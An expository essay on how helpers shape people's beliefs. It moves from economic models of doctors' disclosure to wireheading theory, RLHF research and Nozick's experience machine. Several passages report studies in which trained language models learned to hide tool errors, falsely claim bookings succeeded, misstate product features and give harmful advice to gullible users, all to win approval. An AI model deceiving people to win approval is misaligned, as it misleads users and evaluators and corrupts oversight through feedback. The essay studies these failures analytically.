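Suppose a doctor knows how much Ana's beliefs matter to her, wants only what is best for her, and knows more about her health than she does. An accurate report might frighten her, and a cheerful one might lead her to choose the wrong treatment. Economists have modelled this problem under different assumptions about what the doctor can prove and whether he can commit in advance to what he will tell her. In most of these models, Ana knows what kind of doctor she has and draws the right conclusions from what he says or leaves out.

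### Silence as bad news

Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, studied a helper who can prove what he knows or keep quiet, but can't lie. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, describe the model in terms of a patient awaiting an operation. The doctor finds out whether the operation is low-risk or high-risk. The patient may be an *early resolver*, who wants to know beforehand, or a *late resolver*, who would rather not, and she can show him which she is. While she waits, a late resolver gets

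h · b − n · (b − 0.5)²,

where b is the probability she gives to a good outcome, h measures how much she enjoys expecting one, and n measures how strongly she reacts to definite news of either kind. For an early resolver, the minus sign becomes a plus. Both also care about how the operation turns out, but nothing the doctor says can change that.

Suppose h is 0.5, n is 1, and the two kinds of operation are equally likely. A good outcome has a probability of 0.8 if the operation is low-risk and 0.2 if it is high-risk.

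| What the patient believes | Late resolver | Early resolver |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (b = 0.8) | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Either is equally likely (b = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| High risk (b = 0.2) | 0.01 | 0.19 |

A late resolver's utility averages 0.16 if she always hears the news and 0.25 if she never does, so the doctor would like to say nothing. But if he learns that her operation is low-risk, he tells her, because that raises her utility from 0.25 to 0.31. She knows he would do this, so when he says nothing, she concludes that her operation is high-risk, and his silence upsets her as much as the news would have. In equilibrium, the doctor informs both types of patient, although he cares about the late resolver and knows that she would rather not hear.

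The early resolver also benefits from this reasoning. If the doctor could leave her belief at 0.5, he would be tempted to hide a high risk from her, since 0.25 is more than 0.19. But he can't leave her belief at 0.5 by staying silent, because she would interpret his silence correctly.

By these formulas, the doctor volunteers good news to a late resolver whose belief is 0.5 only if h is more than 0.3 times n. If h were 0.2, hearing that her operation was low-risk would lower her utility from 0.10 to 0.07, and he could keep quiet without alarming her. But h multiplies her belief, so by Eliaz and Spiegler's argument about choices between tests, he couldn't learn h from any record of the tests she took or refused. This may help explain why Caplin and Leahy couldn't use a utility function with standard revealed-preference foundations, meaning one an observer could recover from choices, to work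 out how much an expert should pass on.

Silence is less alarming if the doctor might have nothing to report. In *Emotional Agency* (2006), Kőszegi lets the expert be uninformed some of the time and unable to prove it. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients are well, that the doctor has results for half of each group, and that he passes on only the good ones. Then 25 patients hear that they are well. Of the 75 who hear nothing, 25 are well, so each puts her chance of being well at one third. Hiding the bad results protects the 25 patients who have them, since they would put their chance at zero if he told them. But it also lowers the estimate of the 50 patients whose results he doesn't have, from one half to one third. If comfort is linear in belief, the losses cancel the gains.

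Kőszegi shows that when the patient has a decision to make, an expert may reveal good news and very bad news but hide mediocre news. The expert reveals very bad news because the patient would make a serious mistake without it. In his example, a woman who finds her husband slightly irresponsible spares his feelings, but she is blunt if his irresponsibility threatens the marriage.

### When kindness makes advice worse

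Doctors often rely on judgments that they can't prove to a patient. In Kőszegi's main model, the doctor can only talk, and the patient then chooses between two treatments. The doctor's only aim is to maximise the patient's utility, which has the form of Ana's formula without the cost term and puts weight w on the health she expects.

A doctor who cares about his patient's feelings can convey very little to her. He would always choose the most cheerful comments to go with a recommendation, so she ignores them and learns only from which treatment he recommends. The recommendation still tells her something about her health. An aggressive cancer treatment, for example, makes sense only if there is a reasonable hope of survival, so recommending it also gives her hope.

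Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient, and the numbers show how well each does under each treatment.

| Patient | Aggressive treatment | Comfort care | What she expects from a blunt doctor's advice | What she expects from a kind doctor's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Middling | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Grave | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A blunt doctor, who cares only about health, recommends aggressive treatment to hopeful patients and comfort care to the rest. A kind doctor with w = 0.5 weighs feelings and health equally. If his patients took him for a blunt doctor, recommending aggressive treatment to a middling patient would raise the health she expects from 5 to 10 and lower her actual health by only 1. So he recommends it to her, and patients learn to expect less from this advice. They now expect an average health of 7.5 when he recommends aggressive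 treatment and 4 when he recommends comfort care. The difference of 3.5 still outweighs the loss of 1 for a middling patient but not the loss of 4 for a grave one, so he keeps recommending aggressive treatment to middling patients and comfort care to grave ones.

Average health is 6.67 with the blunt doctor and 6.33 with the kind one. Average expectations fall by the same amount, because patients who understand the advice have expectations that are correct on average. The middling patients feel better with the kind doctor, but the hopeful ones feel less hopeful than their condition warrants, and the grave ones still know that they are grave. Patients would be better off on average, in both health and feelings, if the doctor stopped caring about feelings.

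In the general version, the kind doctor recommends the more hopeful treatment up to the point where

w · (gain in what she expects) = (1 − w) · (loss of health).

The more a patient's feelings matter to her, the worse her advice becomes. At a w of 0.1, this doctor gives the same advice as the blunt one. At 0.6, he would recommend aggressive treatment to a quarter of the grave patients as well, and average health and average expectations would both fall to 6. Kőszegi says strong feelings have a "self-defeating aspect". He also doubts that many doctors can safely be blunt. Anxiety can damage health and make patients less likely to follow instructions, so even a doctor who cares only about health has to consider how his patients feel.

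The patient has some protection in this model because she can ignore advice, but she loses it when the helper acts for her. Kőszegi imagines commanders deciding whether to defend a city that is hard to hold, while their soldiers watch for signs of how the war is going. Suppose an army is equally likely to be strong, stretched or weak. Fighting is worth 10, 4 and 0 in these cases, withdrawing is worth 9, 6 and 4, and w is 0.5. The commanders of a stretched army fight, because withdrawing would make their soldiers think the army was weak. The average result is 6. Commanders who knew nothing about their army's strength would always withdraw, for an average of 6.33. The commanders' private information and their concern for morale each make the soldiers worse off.

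The problem is smaller when mistakes are very harmful, since the doctor then has little room to adjust his advice. It disappears when the right choice leads to the same outcome in every state, as when a power cut will soon be over whatever caused it. It can also help if the patient doesn't know that hospitals admit people only when the results are very bad. The doctor can then send her to hospital without upsetting her, whereas if she knew, admission would terrify her and he would hesitate to send her.

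Professional rules can also help if they remove the doctor's discretion, but such rules are hard to write for cases that need an expert's judgment. Kőszegi gives a cruder example from the years after September 11, when the US Department of Homeland Security kept its public threat level high even with little sign of danger. He argues that officials did this partly because they would have issued an informative warning far too rarely, for fear of alarming the public.

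### Choosing a policy in advance

A helper can do better if, before he learns the facts, he can commit to a rule for what to say in each state. *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015) assumes that he can. The listener knows the rule, updates her belief by Bayes' rule and then acts. The helper wants what she wants, so he chooses the rule that gives her the highest average utility.

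One of their examples concerns a patient who dislikes certainty but needs some information to look after herself. Let q be the probability she gives to being ill, and let x be 1 if she is ill and 0 if she is healthy. She chooses how much to change her life, a, from 0 for no change up to 0.6, the most she can manage. With the strength of her dislike set at 0.64, her utility is

0.64 · q · (1 − q) − E[(x − a)²].

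The first term is the comfort of not knowing, which is greatest when q is 0.5. The second is the harm from changing too much or too little. If she starts with a q of 0.5, the doctor has these main options.

| Policy | What she may come to believe (q) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0.5 | −0.09 |
| Tell her everything | 0 or 1 | −0.08 |
| Recommend drastic changes if she is ill, and in a third of cases if she is healthy | 0 or 0.75 | −0.06 |

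Under the last policy, a healthy patient has a two-thirds chance of being told that she doesn't need to do anything. A patient who hears this knows she is well. All other patients are advised to make changes, such as never smoking again. They know that a quarter of the patients who get this advice are healthy, so they make the changes and keep some hope.

The doctor can find this policy by drawing a line over the patient's reward curve, as Kamenica and Gentzkow did. The curve plots her best achievable utility against q. The line starts at the curve's left end, where q and her utility are both 0, and touches the curve again at a q of 0.75, where her utility is −0.09. The doctor should move her belief to one of these two values of q. Her expected utility is then −0.06, the line's height at her starting belief of 0.5. If she started out more pessimistic, with q above 0.75, the doctor should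 say nothing, because no line between two points on the curve passes above it there.

Lipnowski and Mathevet also describe when simpler policies are best. The doctor should tell a patient everything if the patient would like information even when she couldn't act on it. If she dislikes information but can act on it, the best policy depends on whether her dislike outweighs the information's usefulness. Without the ceiling of 0.6 on her changes, the patient in the example would always want to know everything, because information would help her more than it upset her. If we raised 0.64 to anything above 1, she would want to know nothing.

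If a patient dislikes information in itself, at least one best policy for her doctor consists only of recommendations. She has to know what to do, and any further detail would upset her without improving her decision. A person whose comfort depends on her beliefs may not follow advice given without reasons, but Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that she will always follow a bare recommendation that comes from a best policy. The proof relies on the doctor and the patient wanting the same thing. Recommendations alone are not always enough for people who like information. Someone who hates uncertainty but has no decision to make would learn nothing from a recommendation.

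Some people dislike changing their opinions, whether the news is good or bad. If the discomfort is proportional to the size of the change, partial disclosure is never better than both full disclosure and silence. The helper should tell such a person everything if the information is useful enough to justify the discomfort, and otherwise nothing.

Temptation can make partial disclosure best. Suppose a woman gains 0.5 from investing her money instead of spending it on a holiday, and there is a 40% chance of rain at the resort. The more likely good weather seems, the harder it is for her to resist going. If her adviser says nothing, she invests, but the effort of resisting reduces her gain to 0.3. If he always tells her the forecast, she goes whenever it is good, and her average gain is 0.2. He does best to tell her about only a third of the good forecasts. She then goes on holiday a fifth of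 the time. The rest of the time she thinks rain and good weather are equally likely and invests without a struggle, so her average gain is 0.4. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) conclude that a person who suffers from temptation should not know what she is missing.

All of this depends on the helper keeping to his policy. A doctor who knows that his patient is healthy will want to say so, because needless changes lower her reward by 0.36 and the comfort of not knowing raises it by only 0.12. But if he tells every healthy patient, the advice to change becomes proof of illness, and the average reward falls to −0.08, the same as with full disclosure. Silence becomes bad news in Caplin and Leahy's model for the same reason.

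A doctor can sometimes commit himself through his choice of test. If the law entitles patients to their results, he can't hide what he finds, but he can decide what to look for. In the example, he could order a test that detects every case of the illness and gives a false positive for a third of healthy people. Lipnowski and Mathevet also apply their model to regulators, who set disclosure rules for sellers without knowing the facts of any one sale.

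A helper's goal may differ from the patient's. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) studies how a helper who wants to maximise a patient's chance of survival can use disclosure to persuade him to take a medical test he would otherwise avoid. Such a helper doesn't value the patient's peace of mind in itself, but still has to understand it, because it determines whether the patient will take the test.

### Listeners who take the helper at his word

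When a listener understands her helper's policy and her comfort is linear in belief, as in Ana's formula, the averaging property means that he can raise her average comfort only by improving what will happen to her. The kind doctor's patients lost comfort because they lost health. When her comfort is nonlinear in belief, he can also raise the average by choosing what to disclose, as with the false alarms, but he has to choose by a rule that she knows.

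These limits disappear for the naive patient Kőszegi considers, who assumes that her doctor always recommends the treatment that is best for her health. In the example with three kinds of patient, a kind doctor with w = 0.5 would then recommend aggressive treatment to everyone. Even for a grave patient, the recommendation raises expectations from 5 to 10 and lowers health by only 4.

| | Average health | Average expectation | Average reward |
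|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt doctor | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Kind doctor, patients who understand him | 6.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Kind doctor, naive patients | 5.00 | 10.00 | 7.50 |

In Kőszegi's model, naive patients have the worst health and the highest reward. A naive patient's average reward rises with w, even though her health falls. The doctor has no reason to bind himself to a different policy, because his current one is already the best by the measure he is maximising. Explaining how he chooses his advice would even lower her reward.

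A helper could therefore gain more from a listener's trust than from any careful disclosure policy, even without a curved reward. The models take that trust as given and mostly describe a single consultation, but a patient who has been through several hopeful treatments that didn't help might start to discount the advice. Kőszegi leaves repeated conversations and competition between doctors for patients to later work.

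### What doctors say and patients want

Doctors consider patients' feelings when they decide what to say. Barigozzi and Levaggi cite studies in which physicians found it difficult to reveal sensitive information and adjusted their recommendations to their patients' emotions. According to a summary of Cox and Fritz (2025) in *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry*, doctors fifty years ago commonly did not tell patients that they had terminal cancer, but have since moved towards telling patients more. *1 Question, 5 Answers*, an article in The Paper Gown, a magazine from the appointment-booking company Zocdoc, reports a survey in which almost 20% of doctors did not agree that they should never tell a patient something untrue, and 10% said they had done so in the past year. Doctors have reasons to under-report this, so the true share may be higher. The figures also don't distinguish lies told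 to comfort a patient from lies told to hide a mistake.

Patients differ in what they want to know, as Caplin and Leahy assume. In *Do Patients Want All the Info Available from Their Doctors?* (Sherman, 2017), Russell Golman, who reviewed research on the subject, says that avoiding information is "pretty common". Most people at risk of Huntington's disease decline to be tested for it, and this is well measured, but the disease is incurable, and patients may be more eager to hear about treatable conditions. Refusing a test is also different from wanting a doctor to hide a result he already has.

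The models depend most on how patients interpret what they hear, but there is little evidence about this. *The Doctor as Priest*, an essay in The New Atlantis, describes anxious patients who notice that their anesthesiologist says he thinks everything will be fine but won't guarantee it. These patients discount reassurance much as Kőszegi's sophisticated patient does. But the account is one writer's impression, and a frightened patient awaiting surgery may listen more closely than someone hearing a routine result.

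## Wireheading a person by changing her beliefs

Ana, like Kőszegi's naive patients, believes the reassurance she is given. What would a helper do if it only maximised her reward, R = (1 − w) · p + w · b − c?

### Treating Ana, reassuring her, or both

| What the helper does | True chance of being well (p) | Ana's believed chance (b) | Cost (c) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
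| Treatment | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Reassurance | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.4w |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 + 0.2w |

Treatment gives a reward of 0.6 whatever Ana's belief weight w is. If the helper can do only one thing, it treats her when w is below 0.25 and reassures her when w is above 0.25.

A helper that can both treat and reassure her misleads her at any w above zero, because reassurance subtracts nothing from the reward and adds 0.2w to what treatment alone gives. When w is above 0.5, the helper also stops treating her. At a w of 0.6, for example, reassurance alone gives a reward of 0.74 and doing both gives 0.72, so the helper leaves her chance of being well at 0.5 when it could have raised it to 0.7.

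The helper stops treating Ana because treatment adds less to her reward once the helper has reassured her. If her belief is accurate, treatment raises both p and b by 0.2, which adds 0.2 to her reward at any w, more than the 0.1 that treatment subtracts. If the helper has already raised her belief to 0.9, treatment raises only p, which adds 0.2 · (1 − w). This is less than 0.1 when w is above 0.5. When w is 0.9, the helper would withhold even a treatment that raised her chance of being well by 0.5 if its side effects lowered her reward by 0.06.

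A more persuasive helper that could make Ana certain she was well would prefer reassurance to treatment once w reached 0.2, rather than 0.25. If it could do both, it would still stop treating her at a w of 0.5, because that threshold depends only on treatment having no effect on her belief once she is reassured. If reassurance instead always closed 80% of the gap between her belief and certainty, it would raise her belief to 0.94 with treatment and 0.9 without it, and the helper would keep treating her until w reached 0.625.

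A small penalty for lying would protect Ana if w is low. For example, if misleading her subtracted 0.02 from her reward, perhaps because she might find out, the helper would be honest with her at any w below 0.1.

These results are for the w that the helper acts on, which may not be Ana's own. If she cares only about her health and the helper acts on a w of 0.6, she gets 0.5 instead of 0.6. If her own w is 0.6 and the helper acts on a w of zero, she gets 0.6 instead of 0.74. The second mistake is larger by the formula, but only because it counts false comfort as a full benefit to her.

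### Machines that deceive their own sensors

Much of the theory of wireheading concerns machines that interfere with their own rewards. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists three ways a machine can do this: rewriting the code of its reward function, influencing the users whose feedback trains that function, and manipulating the function's inputs. The survey uses "wireheading" only for rewriting the code, but many writers use it for all three. Reassuring Ana is closest to manipulating inputs, except that the reward function is hers and the input is her belief.

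Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), described input manipulation with a hypothetical device called a *delusion box*. The box sits between an agent and the rest of the world, and the agent can program it to replace what the world would have shown it with anything else. They asked which of four idealised agents would use the box:

- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the highest possible reward at every step.
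- A goal-seeking agent has a goal defined in terms of its observations. It programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets a reward for each correct prediction of its next observation, so it has the box show something easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as it can. It avoids constant use of the box, which would stop it from learning about the world outside.

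The agents may use the box without being sure that it exists. If a reinforcement-learning agent expects an average reward of r without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will start using the box once it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. At an r of 0.6, that is about 0.71. Ring and Orseau argue for most of their claims without giving full proofs, and the agents are too idealised for any real computer to run. They conclude that every agent except the knowledge-seeking one is interested in some inner value and not in its environment.

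Bill Hibbard proposes defining the agent's utility on its model of the world instead of on its observations. An agent whose model includes a delusion box can predict that using it would leave the outside world unchanged. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that the model has to be accurate, though an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may be able to game it by adopting beliefs that it misinterprets.

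Hibbard's solution also defines reward over beliefs, but over those of the acting agent. If the agent judges plans by its present model, it gains nothing by deceiving itself, because it can foresee that the resulting beliefs would be false. When a helper deceives Ana, its own model stays accurate and only hers becomes wrong. A reward based on her beliefs therefore lacks the protection that Hibbard's agent gets from foreseeing its own deception.

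### From the machine's reward to the person's

Abram Demski distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. In the easy problem, which he restates in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an agent tries to predict and maximise the reward it will receive, so it has an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. An *observation-utility agent* avoids this by judging each plan with its current utility function, rather than predicting what that function will report later. If a plan would rewrite the function to always report success, those later reports don't raise the plan's score.

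In the hard problem, the AI wireheads the people it serves, for instance by changing their values to ones that are easier to satisfy. A helper that reassures Ana does something similar, but it changes only her beliefs, not her values.

The solution to the easy problem doesn't help Ana. Even if her helper judges every plan by her current reward function, with w at 0.6, reassurance alone still scores 0.74 and treatment alone 0.6. Her belief is one of the inputs to that function, so the helper can get a high score by changing her belief, without tampering with the function.

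A trained machine might not pursue its reward so single-mindedly. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that an agent which learns from rewards and plans ahead usually has a goal other than maximizing reward. In its account, the agent comes to want whatever first predicts reward well. A child learns to want candy, and when she later finds out that certain brain signals predict the same reward, she doesn't start wanting the signals instead. According to the essay, most people probably have at most a weak wireheading drive, meaning that they want more reward, all else being equal, but also care about other things.

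This makes a machine less likely to take control of its own reward, but it offers Ana little protection. If designers reward a helper for her confidence, it learns to pursue her confidence. If they reward it only for her health, but she was always confident when she was healthy during training, it might learn to pursue either one. The designers couldn't tell which it had learned until she was confident without being healthy, or healthy without being confident, just as someone watching Ruth choose between care homes with accurate reports couldn't tell which she cared about.

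### When a helper gains by changing a belief

A *causal influence diagram* has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects, with separate symbols for the agent's actions and rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses these diagrams to look for side goals that an agent might develop. An agent can gain by influencing a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to its reward, though such a path doesn't guarantee a gain.

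The table applies this test to Ana's belief under four designs.

| What the helper's reward depends on | Path through Ana's belief | How the helper could gain by changing her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Her health, when she has nothing to decide | None | It can't |
| Her health, when she decides whether to have treatment | Action → belief → decision → health → reward | By getting her to make a better decision |
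| Her health and her peace of mind | Action → belief → reward | By making her more hopeful |
| Her rating of the helper | Action → belief → rating → reward | By making its work look good |

A world-state reward doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose Ana refuses treatment because she thinks the side effects will lower her utility by 0.3, when they would actually lower it by 0.1. Correcting her mistake could change her mind. But if she still refuses after hearing the truth, a helper rewarded for her health would gain by exaggerating the benefits.

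*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds similar incentives in assistants that share a person's goals. An assistant may interfere with what the person sees to pass on something it knows. For example, if it hides two clinics that it knows have closed, she will choose one that is open. If she decides by immediate reward alone, the assistant may also interfere to learn her preferences, but this incentive disappears if she can tell it her preferences or if she acts optimally. A third incentive arises when she makes irrational decisions. In an experimental model, assistants with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere, although interference also destroyed useful information.

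These incentives all depend on what the person will do next. Once Ana has made her last decision, a helper rewarded only for her health gains nothing from what she believes. A helper rewarded for her peace of mind still gains from reassuring her, and false reassurance is no longer likely to lead her into a harmful decision.

### When people judge only what they can see

Even if the designers want the helper to care only about Ana's health, as in the last row of the table, training needs feedback, and Ana can only give feedback based on what she believes. Suppose she rates the helper immediately after their conversation, and her rating is the probability she assigns to being well minus the cost of any treatment. Treatment then gets 0.6, reassurance 0.9, and both together 0.8. A helper trained to maximise her ratings would reassure her and leave her untreated, as it would if its designers had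 set w to 1.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem for evaluators who see only part of what a machine does. Let s be a sequence of events, G(s) its true total reward, and o what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator has to guess what happened, so to her the sequence appears to be worth

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′), summed over the sequences s′ that might have happened,

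where B(s′ | o) is the probability she gives to s′ after seeing o. Standard training on human feedback assumes that she saw everything. If the same events always look the same to her, a machine with unlimited feedback learns to maximise the average of G_obs instead of the average of G.

The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero when the other is positive. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, comparing a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with a reference policy:

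- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator.
- *Overjustification* means that it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true reward.

Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The difference between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best, because it looks better than the other policy and is worse. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher, its underestimation error lower, or both.

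In one example, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The first program installs without trouble, but the second may fail. The assistant can skip the second program, or try to install it with error messages either shown or hidden. If the log contains nothing about the second program, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, skipping is worth 1, and a visible failure is worth −2. A hidden failure is worth −3, worse than a visible one because the user also loses the information she needs to fix it. If the log shows no result, she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 0.25, so she estimates the value of the outcome as 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

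| What the assistant does | True average reward | Average reward as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the second program | 1 | 0 |
| Tries, with errors visible | 2 | 2 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 1.5 | 3 |

Training on her feedback would teach the assistant to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, because she overestimates every hidden failure by 3, or 1.5 on average, and the policy of hiding errors looks better to her than the honest one. The honest policy would look best to her only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 0.75.

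Suspicion can lead to the opposite failure. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to discuss what to do next, but spends the whole hour showing how much work they did. A helper trained on Ana's ratings might similarly try to show her how thorough it is by ordering tests she doesn't need.

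Neither failure would arise if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the machine behaved, because her estimates would then be right on average. Kőszegi's sophisticated patients are protected in the same way. Adjusting for what an evaluator can't see sometimes helps a learner, but it may not be enough. For example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant had hidden the error messages, so the learner can't tell from her feedback whether she values the two cases equally.

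Lang and colleagues tested the theory on two small tasks with a simulated evaluator. In the installation task, the machine switched between hiding errors and showing them at exactly the level of evaluator suspicion they had calculated. Their analysis leaves out a machine that tells people directly how well it is doing. A machine that manages someone's savings, for example, could also raise her belief that they are growing by telling her so.

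### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that language models learned to hide failures. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

In one task, a simulated user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. During training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Although nobody had told the model to lie, training made these replies more common because they led to better ratings.

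In other tasks, the model learned to encourage drug use and theft and to agree with extreme political opinions, because the simulated users approved. A user may reward agreement just because she likes it, so these results are weaker evidence about beliefs than the booking task, where the ratings depended on a false belief about the world.

Williams and colleagues also simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users were likely to approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave harmful advice almost only to them. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language stayed about the same as before training. So if people differ in how easily false comfort satisfies them, average results could hide serious harm to a few.

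When a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

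The simulated users may be more gullible than real ones, and the researchers call one of their tasks unrealistic. They argue that even a small share of gullible users would cause the problem. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found in experiments with human evaluators that training on feedback can teach models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

### Ratings before and after people see the outcome

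Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared feedback people give before and after they learn the outcome. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. Buying a product that met the shopper's main requirement had a utility of up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper product would also have met it. Buying one that didn't meet it had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0.

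One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given immediately after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome. A larger language model provided both kinds of rating, so the training again used no real people. With immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell below zero. In one conversation, this version told a shopper who needed an 8K television that two models had that resolution, although none did. The version trained on later ratings told her that none did.

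Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 real people, who shopped for products to meet requirements the researchers had assigned. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
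| Participants' rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants were at first about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, although one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with utility, so they would not have shown which customers it had misled.

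This is good evidence that a model trained to please evaluators in the moment can mislead real people and still satisfy them. It is weaker evidence about how often commercial systems do so, because the chatbots were small, one language model supplied all the training feedback, and the participants were shopping to meet someone else's requirements. The participants lowered their ratings because they found out the truth, so a helper rewarded for their satisfaction would gain by keeping them from finding out. This is easier for some beliefs than others, since a shopper will soon notice what her television can do, but Ruth may never learn how her father is being cared for.

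*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures more directly how language models change what people believe. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and included decisions with real stakes. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how well they work. A model trained on ratings could come to use such tactics more often or more effectively, so a low rate of manipulation would not show that the model was harmless. The experiments test a model's influence on people but do not train it to seek that influence, so they can't show whether rewarding a model for people's beliefs would make it more manipulative.

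*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested how well language models predict changes in people's beliefs during potentially manipulative conversations. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was about 0.3 to 0.5, and the models were systematically wrong about the size of the changes. Even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people, so a helper this accurate would often misjudge how much a particular remark would change Ana's beliefs. The booking model, however, could learn to lie without predicting anyone's beliefs, by trying different replies and repeating the ones that earned good ratings.

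## The experience machine and whether valued beliefs should count

Suppose a helper edits the reports on Ruth's father, and she lives happily with them and never finds out. Whether the helper has done her any good is a question about welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers have argued about this question mostly through a thought experiment called the experience machine.

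### Nozick's argument

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can make a person feel that she is writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years' worth. While inside, she thinks everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. In a version from 1989, the choice is for life, and she doesn't remember making it.

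Nozick wants to refute the view that only experiences matter to how well a life goes. Its best-known form is hedonism about welfare, which counts only pleasure and pain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the most convincing version of the argument looks for the best explanation of people's choices:

1. If only experiences mattered, a person could do no better than to plug in.
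2. Most people would not plug in, even leaving aside their duties to others.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that it really does make a life go better.
5. So experiences are not all that matters.

The argument needs the fourth claim because a fact about what most people want doesn't prove what is good for them. Most people want wealth, for example, but someone who doesn't care about it isn't making a mistake.

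Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug into the machine. People want to do things, not only to experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor kind nor witty. And the machine limits them to a world made by other people. He then imagines improved machines, including one that turns a person into whoever she would like to be and one that produces any result in the world that she would have produced. He finds these disturbing too, because they live people's lives for them.

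The 1989 version adds an example closer to Ruth's case. Nozick asks whether parents would want their child to have a happy life that depended on deceptions the child would never detect. In this life, critics only pretend to admire the child's art, and his partner is secretly unfaithful. He is happy because he thinks he is loved. Nozick argues that he wants this belief to be true, and that his enjoyment depends on his wanting it.

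A person can refuse the machine and still value feelings. Nozick calls happiness precious and doesn't object to using the machine for a while. In Ana's formula, a woman's reward is (1 − w)p + wb, where p measures how closely her life matches what she wants, b measures how closely she believes it does, and w is the weight on her beliefs. If p and b are both 0.6 outside the machine, her reward there is 0.6 for any w. Inside, p is 0 and b is 1, so her reward is w. She should refuse whenever w is below 0.6, even at 0.5, where her beliefs count as much as her actual life. Refusing is therefore evidence against a w of 1, but it doesn't show that w is 0.

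### The deceived businessman

The machine changes many things, including what a person does all day and whom she meets. In 1994, the philosopher Shelly Kagan described a case that changes much less. A businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him. In a second version of his life, everything seems the same to him, but his family, colleagues and community are all pretending for their own gain, and he dies without finding out. The two lives contain the same pleasure, so a hedonist has to call them equally good, yet the first seems better.

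Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that this reaction is partly moral. They argue that only the real life contributes something to the world, so people may prefer it to the deceived life without thinking it is better for the businessman himself.

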